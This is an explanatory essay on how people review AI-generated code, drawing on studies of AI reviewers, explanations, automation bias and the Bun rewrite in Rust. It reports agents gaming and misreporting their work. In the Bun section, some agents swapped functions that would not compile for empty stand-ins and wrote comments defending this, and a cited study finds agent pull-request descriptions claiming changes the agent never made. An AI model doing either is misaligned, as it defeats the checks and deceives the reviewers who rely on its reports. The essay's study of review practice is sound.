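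Small pull requests can hide a poor design even when every line is correct. Suppose the agent adds refunds to the shop's website, phone app and customer service program, with a separate pull request for each. Each pull request has its own short, readable copy of the refund rule, with the right comparison and a test for day 30. A reviewer could approve all three without noticing the duplication. If the shop later extends the limit to 45 days and someone updates only two copies, customers will get different answers depending on where they ask.

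By the time the third pull request arrives, the team has already accepted the design twice, so a reviewer who objects to it is asking for two finished pieces of work to be redone. To prevent this, someone has to look at the plan for all three before the first one merges. Yet in Newman and colleagues' survey, more reviewers agreed than disagreed that code authors now discuss design with them less in advance. An overview like the one Heander and colleagues propose would help only if it covered the whole series.

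## Do comments, explanations and AI reviewers lighten the work?

Even when a change is small and well ordered, the reviewer still has to work out what the code does. An author or a model can help by explaining it in a comment, a pull request description or a chatbot's answer. A good explanation gives the reviewer part of a mental model, but the reviewer also has to read the explanation and check it against the code.

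AI reviewers, which read a change and comment on it, have the same trade-off. They now find a large share of known faults, and many users call them helpful. But in the two controlled experiments described below, help from a model either raised readers' mental load or saved them no time.

### An explanation can repeat the fault

Suppose a model adds a comment to the refund function, working only from the code:

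```python
    # Refund if fewer than 30 days have passed since delivery.
    if days_since_delivery < 30:
```

The comment is accurate, and it saves the reviewer from decoding the `<`. It also repeats the fault in English. If the model had worked from the shop's policy, it might have written this instead:

```python
    # Customers can claim up to and including day 30.
    if days_since_delivery < 30:
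```

Now the comment and the code disagree. A reviewer who compares them will see that one must be wrong, but a reviewer who reads only the comment will think the function is correct. Comments that state the policy therefore expose this fault only to someone who also reads the code. Comments that restate the code can speed up reading, but they don't expose the fault.

### Reading code with a chatbot

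White and colleagues measured the cognitive load of this extra reading. Their 20 participants, students from two Java-based courses, each read six pieces of code, two each of about 30, 45 and 70 lines. For one of each pair, they could ask Google's Gemini chatbot anything on a second monitor. They then answered four multiple-choice questions without the chatbot, but with the code still on screen. Throughout, they pressed a button when they felt a vibration, and slower presses indicated a higher load.

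Students reacted 11.2% more slowly when they had the chatbot. The slowdown was 12.7% while they were reading and 6.93% during the quiz, when the chatbot was no longer available. It appeared at all three lengths of code, and experience with Java had no detectable effect on it. Students' ratings of workload and difficulty did not change significantly, and neither did their understanding. Quiz scores averaged 3.22 out of 4 with the chatbot and 3.23 without it.

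White and colleagues attribute the delay to extra work created by the chatbot. Students still had to understand the code, but they also had to word questions, read long answers and decide whether to believe them. The researchers suspect that the delay persisted in the quiz because students who had relied on explanations had a weaker mental model of the code. That is plausible, but the nearly identical scores don't show weaker understanding, and tiredness from the reading phase could have caused the same delay.

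Some students read the code themselves and asked the chatbot only to confirm what they thought. Most used its answers as a guide to the code, checking them when the logic looked complex and often accepting them when it looked simple. About a quarter largely read the explanations instead of the code, and one of these students reported having "missed a lot of vital information" as a result. The refund function looks simple, so many of the students would probably have accepted an explanation of it without checking it.

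The experiment has several limits as a guide to professional review:

- The participants were novices, and half of them rarely or never used language models. Practised users might handle a chatbot with less effort, especially one built into their code editor.
- The code was short, and students got full marks on about half the tasks, which left little room for the chatbot to improve their scores.
- Students had to spend a minimum time on each piece of code, so the experiment couldn't show whether the chatbot would have saved time.
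- Nobody had to find a fault.

A higher load can also mean people are more engaged, and White and colleagues acknowledge that the extra effort might have helped on harder code. The evidence that students didn't notice the extra effort is weaker than the evidence that they made it. Each student rated only six tasks but pressed the button about 400 times, so the ratings could easily have missed a small increase.

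### Comments make people readier to use code

Comments take less effort to consult than a chatbot, because the reader doesn't have to ask for them. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) tested whether comments affect how much AI-generated code people adopt. The 173 participants first tried to solve a JavaScript puzzle alone. They then saw a solution by GPT-4, either with or without comments, and could use as much of it as they liked to revise their own.

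Li and colleagues measured adoption by how closely each final program resembled GPT-4's solution, rather than by asking people how much they had used. They left comments out of the comparison, so copying a comment didn't count as adopting code. People who saw comments adopted significantly more of the code, and their level of expertise made no clear difference. But the effect was small. Comments and expertise together explained only about 5% of the variation in adoption, a figure calculated here from the published statistics.

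All of GPT-4's solutions were correct, so adopting more of the code was reasonable. Comments might make people equally ready to accept faulty code, but this experiment couldn't test that. Li and colleagues summarise earlier research suggesting that comments can both inform and persuade. In a study by Kolodziej, people understood commented code faster and answered more questions about it correctly. Börstler and Paech found that even poor comments made code seem more readable.

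Ye and colleagues found that some generated comments only repeat the code. A team could ask its coding agents to comment instead on what the code can't show, such as where a 30-day limit comes from and whether it includes day 30.

### When the description doesn't match the code

Reviewers usually see the pull request's description before any comments in the code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. They based 40% of the score on whether the agent had changed the types of file it mentioned, 30% on whether the description's length suited the amount of code changed, and 30% on whether its wording suited the type of task.

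By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were badly mismatched. The rate varied from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers also read 432 descriptions that were at least partly wrong. The most common problem was that the description included changes the agent had not made, which occurred in 45.4% of them. Significant changes were missing from 22.0%, and 18.8% contained only generic or placeholder text.

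When Gong and colleagues checked the score against 600 descriptions they had labelled by hand, about 74% of its warnings were correct, but it flagged only 55% of the bad mismatches. Correcting for both errors raises the estimate to roughly 2.4%. Even this estimate leaves out the most dangerous cases for a reviewer. If the refund pull request's description said refunds were allowed "up to and including day 30", it would match the files, the length and the task, and the score would not detect that it contradicts `< 30`.

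Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with badly mismatched descriptions and 80.0% of the others. Accepted pull requests took an average of 55.8 hours to merge if their descriptions were mismatched and 16.0 hours if they were not. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that bad descriptions undermine trust, but Copilot accounts for much of the gap in acceptance. It produced 234 of the 406 mismatched descriptions, and projects accepted 3.4% of those pull requests. Some may have been abandoned attempts, since the researchers advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and messages such as "I'm starting to work on it". Without Copilot, the published figures give acceptance rates of about 62% for pull requests with mismatched descriptions and 82% for the rest.

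Other comparisons suggest that most agent descriptions are broadly accurate. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions matched the meaning of the code changes at least as closely as people's did. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* reports that agents were better at describing individual commits, while people were better at summarising a whole pull request. These comparisons measure whether the text and the code are about the same things, so they would also miss the error about day 30. An agent's description is usually good enough to show a reviewer where to start, but it is poor evidence that the code follows the rule stated in the description.

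### Faster decisions in a million pull requests

AI reviewers also provide explanations, and they often start the discussion. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects that had each moved from human review to early language-model reviewers and then to agents. The researchers grouped the projects by how quickly they had adopted each kind of AI reviewer.

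They measured efficiency as the number of days from opening a pull request to accepting or rejecting it, divided by thousands of lines changed. To assess quality, they looked for six "review smells", or warning signs in the review process.

| How projects adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Days per 1,000 lines before AI | Change after agents arrived | Pull requests with a smell before AI | Change after agents arrived |
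|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | −2.5 | 83.8% | +2.0 points, not significant |
| Early language models first | 22% | 5.4 | −0.1, not significant | 83.6% | +4.4 points |
| Quickly, once agents arrived | 32% | 10.4 | −4.5 | 81.0% | +2.5 points, not significant |

Two of the three groups became more efficient, but part of that gain may come from measuring efficiency in days per thousand lines. A one-day decision works out to 10 days per thousand lines for a 100-line change but only 5 for a 200-line change. In the two groups that improved, reviews involving agents were more likely to concern changes of over 500 lines. Some of the gain still appears to be real, because in those groups reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents were also less likely to take more than two days, and that measure doesn't depend on size.

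The measure of quality is further from what most people would mean by the word. A pull request had a smell if any of these was true:

- The decision took more than two days.
- The same reviewer, human or AI, reviewed at least half of the author's pull requests.
- The change was longer than 500 lines.
- Reviewers asked for changes more than three times.
- The description was empty or lacked context.
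- Nobody but the author took part in the review.

None of these smells is a missed fault. Once agents were in use, 71% to 75% of human-only reviews had a smell, compared with 78% to 86% of reviews involving agents. Most of the difference came from repeated use of the same reviewer, and any project that has one AI reviewer check every pull request will have that smell. Zhong and colleagues worry that relying on one reviewer narrows the range of views. That is a reasonable concern, because a model may keep missing the same kind of fault. But their finding of no improvement in quality doesn't show that AI reviewers failed to help people find faults.

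The discussions suggest how reviews became faster. In most discussions that an agent started or that involved several agents, the agent summarised the change and a person replied with one short comment. In one, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. That reviewer may have read the code carefully, but someone who had read only the agent's summary could have written the same short reply.

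### What people say about AI reviewers

Newman and colleagues found that people who use AI reviewers often say the tools make review faster and better, but that using them was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), the company's report on its own tool, four of nine developers agreed that the tool saved them time.

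A survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publication LeadDev was less favourable. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say…*, reports that 38% said review had slowed since they adopted AI, while 25% said it had become faster. These answers cover all uses of AI, including writing code, so they don't isolate the effect of AI reviewers. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if companies see review as a bottleneck. Of those surveyed, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags.

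That checking helps explain how an AI reviewer can be useful without reducing the total work. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's comments with human reviewers' comments on 179 pull requests. ChatGPT suggested only 10% of the improvements that people had suggested. About 40% of its many other points were meaningful, but someone would have had to read and dismiss the rest.

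Code authors also seem to find AI suggestions less useful. Zhong and colleagues' earlier study of 300 projects found that code authors adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, a significantly lower share than for suggestions from people. The AI suggestions they adopted added more length and complexity to the code, which could make the next review harder.

Zhong and colleagues cite two field studies of AI-assisted review with differing results. In the study by Aðalsteinsson and colleagues, AI assistance reduced reviewers' cognitive load and improved their understanding. Cihan and colleagues examined 4,335 pull requests in industry and found that developers acted on many of the AI's comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average, and some comments were wrong or irrelevant.

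### How many faults do AI reviewers find?

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 open-source pull requests that each contained a bug. In half of them, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge, and in the rest, people found it later. The AI reviewers were not told that the changes contained bugs.

The best AI reviewer ran on Claude Opus 5, and its five highest-ranked comments identified 71.9% of the bugs. With Claude Opus 4.6, a model from about five months earlier, the figure was 47.7%. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub makes the review tool they used.

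AI reviewers had more trouble with large or mixed changes and with bugs that weren't visible in the diff. Their performance dropped by up to 25.5% on code from two large company codebases, where 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source code. The AI reviewers also sometimes believed a misleading description or comment. If a comment wrongly says the refund function includes day 30, an AI reviewer may believe it, just as a hurried person might. Yang and colleagues counted the known bugs each AI reviewer found, but not how many of its other comments were wrong, so the results don't show how much checking the AI reviewers would create.

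They estimate that people and the best AI reviewer would together find 82.1% of the bugs. People had caught half, and the AI reviewer found 64.2% of the rest (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.642 = 0.821). This estimate assumes that people would still catch the same bugs if they saw the AI's comments.

### AI comments change where people look

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, give reason to doubt that assumption. They asked 29 developers to review small programs seeded with problems ranging from duplicated code and misleading documentation to logic errors. The developers did some reviews from scratch, started others from a review by GPT-4, and started the rest from a review that listed every seeded problem. The researchers had written the complete reviews themselves but told participants that a model had generated them.

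| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded problems in the final review, typical share | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Total time, average | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the seeded problems on average, yet developers who started from them typically reported no more of these problems than developers working alone. They concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had commented on, and most of the extra problems they reported were minor. GPT-4's comments had replaced part of the developers' own search.

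Developers who received the complete review kept nearly all of its comments, so they usually reported every seeded problem. But they saved no time, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time weren't statistically significant, and with only 24 reviews of each kind, the experiment could have missed a modest saving.

Current AI reviewers find far more faults than GPT-4, which is now an old model, so a person who starts from their comments would probably find more faults than a person working alone. But checking the comments may take no less time, and a person who looks only where the AI has commented is unlikely to find what it missed.

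Tufano and colleagues recommend reading the code before the AI review. They didn't test this order and don't expect it to save time, but it would preserve the independent search that Yang and colleagues' estimate depends on. In the refund function, a reviewer might then think to try day 30 before an AI comment about the unnecessary `else` draws their attention to the lines below the fault.

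## Does clean-looking code make reviewers miss faults?

Reviewers can see whether code is tidy before they check its logic. When a person wrote the code, careless names and uneven layout may be a warning that the author was careless about the logic too. Some practitioners say generated code lacks this warning because it can look clean and still be wrong. They worry that reviewers then relax and miss faults.

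The evidence supports only part of this argument. Tidiness is a poor guide to whether generated code is correct, and poor explanations can leave readers more confident but less accurate. But no experiment seems to have tested whether tidiness itself makes people miss faults by giving reviewers the same generated fault in both tidy and untidy code.

### Losing a warning sign

The argument depends on three claims: untidy human code has more faults, generated code looks tidy even when it is wrong, and reviewers treat tidy code as safer.

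The claim about human code has some support, since CodeScene's researchers found more defects in poorly structured files. The claim about generated code is partly true. Ye and colleagues found that such code is not uniformly tidy, but in an older comparison by Santa Molison and colleagues, the code with the fewest warnings also failed most often.

There is less evidence that reviewers rely on tidiness. In a survey of 239 practitioners, Rahman and colleagues asked what shapes initial trust in a human-written pull request. The most common answers were the author's track record (77.9%), familiarity with that part of the program (72.5%) and experience (59.6%). Visible code quality came up only among the five write-in answers. By their own account, reviewers mostly judge the author, though they may still respond to tidiness without noticing it.

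Uniformly tidy code can make reviewers miss faults even when it doesn't fool them, because they can't use untidiness to decide what to read first. Suppose 20 of 100 changes are faulty, and a reviewer has time to read only 50 closely. If the changes are human-written and 15 of the faulty ones are among the 50 untidiest, the reviewer can reach those 15 by reading the untidiest first. If the changes are generated and all look equally tidy, a random 50 would include about 10 of the faulty ones, so the reviewer would miss about five more despite reading just as carefully.

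These numbers are invented, but they illustrate two problems that people often confuse. If tidiness merely no longer helps reviewers judge where faults are likely, they need other ways to choose what to read closely, such as the risk ratings Heander and colleagues proposed. If tidiness also makes reviewers read less carefully, they would miss even more faults, and choosing better where to look would not fully solve the problem.

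### A tidy function that counts from the wrong date

Suppose a coding agent writes this version of the refund function:

```python
def is_refund_due(order, request_date):
    """Decide whether the customer is owed a refund."""
    if order.already_refunded:
        return False
    if not order.has_arrived:
        return False
    days_since_order = (request_date - order.order_date).days
    return days_since_order <= 30
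```

The names are accurate, nothing is nested, and `<=` correctly includes the thirtieth day. But the function counts the 30 days from the order, while the shop's policy counts them from delivery. If a customer orders on 1 March and the parcel arrives on 6 March, the policy allows a refund until 5 April, but the function refuses one after 31 March.

No improvement to the text could reveal this fault to someone who doesn't know the policy. The same function would be correct for another shop that counts from the order date. A reader who sees only the function can't distinguish the two cases, either by reading carefully or by using a readability score.

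The tests may not catch the fault either. If the agent wrote them from its own code, they would check that the function accepts a request 30 days after the order and refuses one on day 31, and both would pass. A test based on the policy would use an order that took several days to arrive, and it would fail.

Readability does help a reviewer who knows the rule. They can easily see from the name `days_since_order` that the function counts days from the order, which conflicts with "30 days from delivery".

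Faults like this don't make code look complicated. Improta and colleagues advise reviewers not to focus only on excessive complexity, because generated code is often compact and regular.

### What practitioners say about polished code

*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reviewed blogs and other informal writing about vibe coding, in which people build software mainly by instructing a model. Some writers warned that clean, working output could hide subtle logic errors that appear only later. Of 114 remarks about code quality, 68% described the code as fast but flawed, and only 3% called it high quality and clean.

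A survey of people who code this way, *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), found similarly mixed views. Participants moderately agreed that generated code can be clean and well structured, but also said it may appear correct despite deeper problems. Experienced and inexperienced programmers gave much the same answers.

In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 158 people explained why they found AI-written pull requests harder to approve. Of these, 46 (29.1%) mentioned code that was plausible but wrong, and 64 (40.5%) mentioned missing knowledge of the project or its field, such as business rules and undocumented constraints. The wrong-date refund function has both problems, because it looks plausible and the reviewer needs to know a business rule to find the fault.

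These accounts show that reviewers encounter faults in clean-looking code, but not that the clean appearance made the faults harder to find. People can describe only faults that someone eventually noticed, and they may remember a mistake in polished code better because it surprised them. To estimate the effect of polish, researchers would need to compare how often the same reviewers miss equally difficult faults in polished and untidy code.

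The earlier experiments on complex code and abbreviated names give little reason to think messier code would be safer. The misleading names that Avidan and Feitelson found are a partial exception, but unlike an accurate name such as `days_since_order`, a misleading name is wrong as well as easy to read.

### Does it help to know that a model wrote the code?

If people trust tidy code because they assume a careful person wrote it, they might check it harder when told that a model wrote it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, tested the effect of telling people this, using an early version of GitHub Copilot. Of their 28 participants, 24 were students.

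Each participant had 20 minutes to check and repair each of three small Java programs: a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a system for managing a zoo. Copilot had written parts of each program, and the researchers had chosen instructions that led it to make 12 representative errors. They told half the participants where the code came from. All participants could run the programs and ask Copilot for help.

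| | Told that Copilot wrote it | Not told | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults repaired | 57.7% | 44.6% | 0.04 |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.04 |
| Total time with eyes resting on text, per task | 254 s | 207 s | 0.05 |
| Uses of search and code-tracing tools, per task | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.08 |

Participants who knew the code's origin repaired on average about 1.5 more of the 12 faults. They also seemed to search more and work harder, which suggests that their better result came with a higher cognitive load. But Tang and colleagues compared the groups on more than twenty measures, so one or two differences could easily have reached the usual 0.05 significance threshold by chance. The evidence for extra searching is especially weak.

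Of the 14 people who hadn't been told that a model wrote the code, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised it. Across both groups, 11 of the 28 praised the code's style and readability, and some of them rated it above human code. One said its names were better than the very simple ones many programmers use. Others complained that the code was repetitive.

One part of the zoo program shows why style is a poor guide to correctness. Copilot had to create a lion from its name, and it gave the animal feathers, which was obviously wrong, and the wrong default conservation status. To find the second mistake, participants needed the instructions, which gave the correct value. Yet people who knew that Copilot had written the code spent 28% less time reading the instructions. They may have relied on comments in the code that repeated much of the same information. In a real project, the comments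 may not include the policy, so reading the requirements less would be a bad habit.

All the participants knew they were supposed to find and repair mistakes, unlike a reviewer who opens a pull request that may be fine. This may also help explain why an AI label had no clear effect on Singh and colleagues' participants, who had only one proposed edit to search. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, labeling code records where it came from but doesn't verify it. The same work recommends judging labels by how reviewers behave and what they repair, rather than by how many changes are labeled.

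### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. It could lead someone to accept even an ugly answer because it came from a machine. Being misled by polish is a different problem, since a tidy function could mislead a reviewer who believes a colleague wrote it.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives an example of how such a mistake could spread. An agent links a small change in a program's appearance to the wrong ticket, and the author approves the link without checking. Other agents then use that ticket to summarise the change and choose its reviewers, so the summary is wrong and the reviewers have the wrong expertise.

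This scenario is hypothetical. In support, the paper cites research by Sabouri and colleagues in which developers readily accepted AI suggestions at first but eventually kept only 52% of them. This suggests that people accept some suggestions too easily. It also shows that they later change or remove many of them, so acceptance doesn't always mean lasting trust.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) report more direct evidence from an experiment on explanations. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are statements in code about what must be true when it runs. Low-quality explanations reduced the odds of a correct judgment by 42%. A programmer who would otherwise judge 60% of assertions correctly would then judge about 47% correctly. Yet average confidence was higher, at 4.25 out of 5 instead of 3.99.

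For the wrong-date refund function, such an assertion might be `days_since_order <= 30`, with an explanation that refunds are available for 30 days. The explanation sounds right because it repeats the policy's number, but it leaves out which date the 30 days start from. The experiment is the closest available evidence that fluent material can mislead people checking code, but it tested the wording of explanations rather than the tidiness of code.

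People can also become too confident in code they wrote with a model's help. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 people did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The participants were writing code rather than reviewing someone else's, so they may have wanted to believe in their own work.

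### Suggestions that nobody looked at

*An Eye for AI*, an eye-tracking study by Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz presented at a software engineering conference in April 2026, recorded where 35 professional and student developers looked as they programmed with a tool that suggests code. The developers never looked at about half of the suggestions and spent an average of about 0.9 seconds on each of the others. This might seem to show extreme automation bias, but they left more than 75% of the suggestions they looked at unused.

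But a suggestion in a code editor is very different from a pull request. It appears while someone is typing, often before they want help, and disappears if they keep typing. Ignoring a suggestion keeps its code out of the program, whereas approving a pull request adds all its code, including any lines the reviewer didn't read. If developers used only suggestions they had looked at, they used at most about one in eight of those shown, which suggests that they were highly selective.

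The main drawback, the researchers conclude, was that each suggestion disrupted the flow of work. Even a glance of less than a second breaks a programmer's concentration. A glance is also too short to check a refund rule against a policy, but the study doesn't show how long people spend on code they mean to keep, or on someone else's pull request. Students may be less selective. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Applebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites recent interviews and similar studies suggesting that students don't evaluate code completions critically.

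### What reviewers say they do

Most reviewers say they are more suspicious of generated code. Among Rahman and colleagues' respondents, 64.9% initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, 24.3% trusted both equally, and 10.9% trusted the AI-written ones more.

Respondents also chose what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it. For AI-written pull requests, 55.2% chose being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. Tests that cover the risky behaviour were chosen by 23.8% for AI-written pull requests and 41.0% for human-written ones. Reasoning through cases is a good way to find the original day-30 error. It would also expose the wrong-date fault, but only if the reviewer knew the policy and thought of a parcel that took several days to arrive.

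This answer doesn't entirely fit how respondents said they check difficult logic. Fewer said they mentally step through AI-written code (46.2%) than human-written code (56.4%). More said they run or inspect tests when the code is AI-written (65.0%, compared with 52.1%) or rewrite part of the logic themselves (20.5%, compared with 11.1%). The average number of methods they used hardly changed. Reviewers may run tests to investigate generated code without accepting a passing test as enough reason to approve it, but it is less clear how they reason through more cases while stepping through the code less.

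In a companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners when they would put off a detailed review of an AI-written pull request. The most common reason was a vague or generic AI-generated description, chosen by 64.9%. About half would put off a very large change that its author had not divided up, and the same share would put off a change that altered the program's behaviour without adding tests. Only 19.2% said they applied the same entry requirements whoever wrote the code.

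The two papers evidently report the same survey. Both began with 261 responses and kept 239 from 31 countries, and they give identical figures for experience and the same ethics approval number. The companion paper adds detail because it analyses different questions, but it doesn't independently confirm that reviewers are suspicious. Both papers also report a figure of 64.9%, but this is a coincidence, as it describes a different answer in each.

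### Signals that are harder to fake

The companion paper uses signalling theory to explain why polish has lost some of its value. A signal is informative when it is harder to produce without the quality it is supposed to show. Writing a clear description used to require some understanding of the change. Now someone can submit a fluent description and tidy code without understanding either.

Rahman and colleagues asked which signals make an AI-written pull request from a newcomer credible. Among respondents, 82.4% rated a professional response to initial feedback as highly influential, and 81.2% said the same of evidence of testing beyond "it works for me." Only 23.4% gave an active GitHub profile the same weight. A model can help someone write a polite reply, but it is harder for them to keep answering specific questions about a change they don't understand.

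For the refund function, a reviewer could ask what happens to a customer whose parcel took five days to arrive. A reviewer who knows the policy would probably notice the wrong date while working out the answer, but one who forwards the question to the agent might return a fluent explanation that repeats the mistake of counting from the order date.

Of 200 respondents who described a relevant change in their habits, 62.5% mentioned checking actively instead of trusting how the code looks. One used to skim routine code and new tests but now reads them with "maximum scrutiny". This is weak evidence that tidy, familiar-looking code used to get less attention, at least from this reviewer.

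### Suspicion and calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when people rely on something as much as its reliability, the risk and the available evidence justify. Too much trust leads reviewers to approve faulty changes, while too little wastes time and leads them to reject good ones. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 2% of its documentation edits and 20% of its changes to refund rules. A reviewer with calibrated trust would skim the documentation edits and check each refund rule against the policy. A reviewer who distrusted every change equally would spend as long on a spelling correction as on a new time limit for refunds.

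Respondents' answers varied with the kind of change. The companion paper asked how likely they would be to accept a change that had passed its automated checks, without asking for more explanation:

| Type of change | Likely to accept if human-written | Likely to accept if AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
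| Reorganising code without changing its behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Reviewers were already cautious about security, whoever wrote the code. The largest gap was for reorganised code, where an author says that behaviour has stayed the same but automated checks may not prove it, so it is sensible to want more evidence. But the table can't show whether reviewers' trust is well calibrated, because that would require knowing how often each kind of change is wrong.

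The gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship. Respondents always answered about human-written code first, which may have encouraged them to contrast the two. The question about AI-written code also emphasized human explanation more. People may also want to appear careful when answering survey questions about their standards.

The difference is smaller in records of real reviews than the survey answers suggest. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-labelled pull requests drew slightly more human comments, which is consistent with slightly closer scrutiny, but approvals without comments were also rising.

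Reviewers can distrust generated code and still approve it with little checking. They may not know that a model wrote a given function, as most of the uninformed participants in Tang and colleagues' study didn't, or they may have too many changes waiting for review. They may also check carefully but not know the rule the code should follow. A suspicious reviewer could trace every line of the wrong-date function, try day 30, rerun the tests and still approve it, because none of those checks would show which date the shop counts from.

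## Can people still check generated code where failure is dangerous?

A reviewer who knows exactly what the code should do still needs time to read it. In May 2026, coding agents took 11 days to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in a different programming language. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. If one person read 400 lines an hour for 40 hours a week, reading that many lines once would take about 33 weeks. The change he merged added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 63 weeks at the same rate.

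Bun's developers can repair most mistakes in the next release, but in aircraft and medical devices, a missed fault can kill someone before anyone can fix it. People in those fields have long made code easier to check by restricting what programmers may write. Some researchers now propose that people stop reading most code and read a statement of what it must do instead.

### How one engineer checked a million lines

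Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, whose Claude model wrote the new version. He did not read all of the new code. Much of his confidence came from tests that already worked on the old version, which call Bun from outside and so work whatever language Bun is written in. On Linux, the final run included 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and that the agents had not skipped or deleted any.

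At least two AI reviewers also examined each change. They saw only the diff, without the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they found code that compiled and looked plausible but freed a piece of memory immediately after giving it to a library to close later.

Sumner read the agents' translation guide, watched their output and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences. He also read "a lot of the code" with the old and new versions side by side. These spot checks were practical because the agents had translated file by file and kept the old structure. When he found a recurring problem, he changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. For example, when functions would not compile, some agents replaced them with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending the change. He told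 the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

By July, users and developers had found 19 new faults, all since fixed, while the new version had fixed 128 old ones. Most of the new faults came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. One line checked a condition by calling a function that the program also needed for other reasons. The old language ran the call in every version of Bun. Rust, the new language, removes such checks from the version that users receive, so the call disappeared too. The two lines matched so well that someone comparing them could easily have approved the translation.

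The port is good evidence that one person can supervise a huge change without reading all of it, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The old program showed what the new one should do, and tests already existed from years of development. A team writing software for a new medical device has no earlier program to compare against and no existing tests.

### Restricting code to make it checkable

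Moving to Rust also shifted some of the checking to the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Rust's compiler rejects code that uses memory after freeing it, a common fault in the old Bun. Programmers can switch off some of these protections, but only inside blocks marked `unsafe`, which hold about 27,000 of Bun's roughly 780,000 lines of Rust. At 400 lines an hour, someone could read those lines in about 68 hours, compared with 1,950 hours for all the Rust code. A reviewer looking for this kind of memory error can start with the `unsafe` blocks, though the rest of the code can still contain faults.

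In 2006, Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) applied the same idea to C in *The Power of 10*, which proposes ten rules for safety-critical code. Several of the rules reduce what a reader has to consider at once.

| Rule | What it does for the person or tool checking the code |
|---|---|
| Use only simple control flow, with no jumps and no functions that call themselves | Every chain of calls comes to an end, so a tool can trace them all |
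| Give every loop a fixed limit | The loop cannot run forever |
| Do not request new memory while the program is running | The team can work out the most memory the program will need before using it |
| Keep each function to one printed page | A reader can see the whole function at once |
| Put at least two assertions in each function | The program checks its own assumptions as it runs |
| Make each piece of data visible to as little code as possible | Fewer lines could have changed a value that looks wrong |

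To see what the loop rule saves, suppose the refund shop links each order to the customer's previous one, and a function follows the links to the oldest:

```python
while order.previous is not None:
    order = order.previous
```

If damaged data link the oldest order back to the newest, this loop never ends. To rule that out, the reviewer has to find every place in the program that changes `previous`. A fixed limit makes the search unnecessary:

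```python
for _ in range(1000):
    if order.previous is None:
        break
    order = order.previous
```

This version stops after 1,000 steps, whatever the data contain. The limit is visible in the code, though the reviewer still has to ask what should happen when a customer has more than 1,000 orders.

Holzmann kept the list short because most coding guidelines contain well over a hundred rules, some with questionable justification, and he thought programmers were more likely to follow ten. JPL later drew on his rules in its own standard for mission-critical flight software. According to NASA, JPL developers reacted positively, which is evidence that people will accept the rules but doesn't establish that the rules prevent faults.

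Logic alone can justify some rules, such as giving loops a fixed limit so that they end. It is less certain that the rules help human readers. Singh and colleagues found that reviewers accepted more incorrect revisions of complex code, which gives some support to simple control flow. But the refund function is short, has no loops and never calls itself, and it still refuses customers on day 30.

### Coding standards and generated code

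MISRA C, which began in the car industry, is a much longer set of rules for using C in critical systems. Its treatment of generated code depends partly on whether anyone will read it. According to eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, the 2025 edition moved guidance on automatically generated code into a separate document. Jill Britton of the tool supplier Perforce explained that some rules don't apply to code that no person reads or modifies. Her example was the rule about confusing the letter l with the number 1, or O with 0, which exists only to help human readers.

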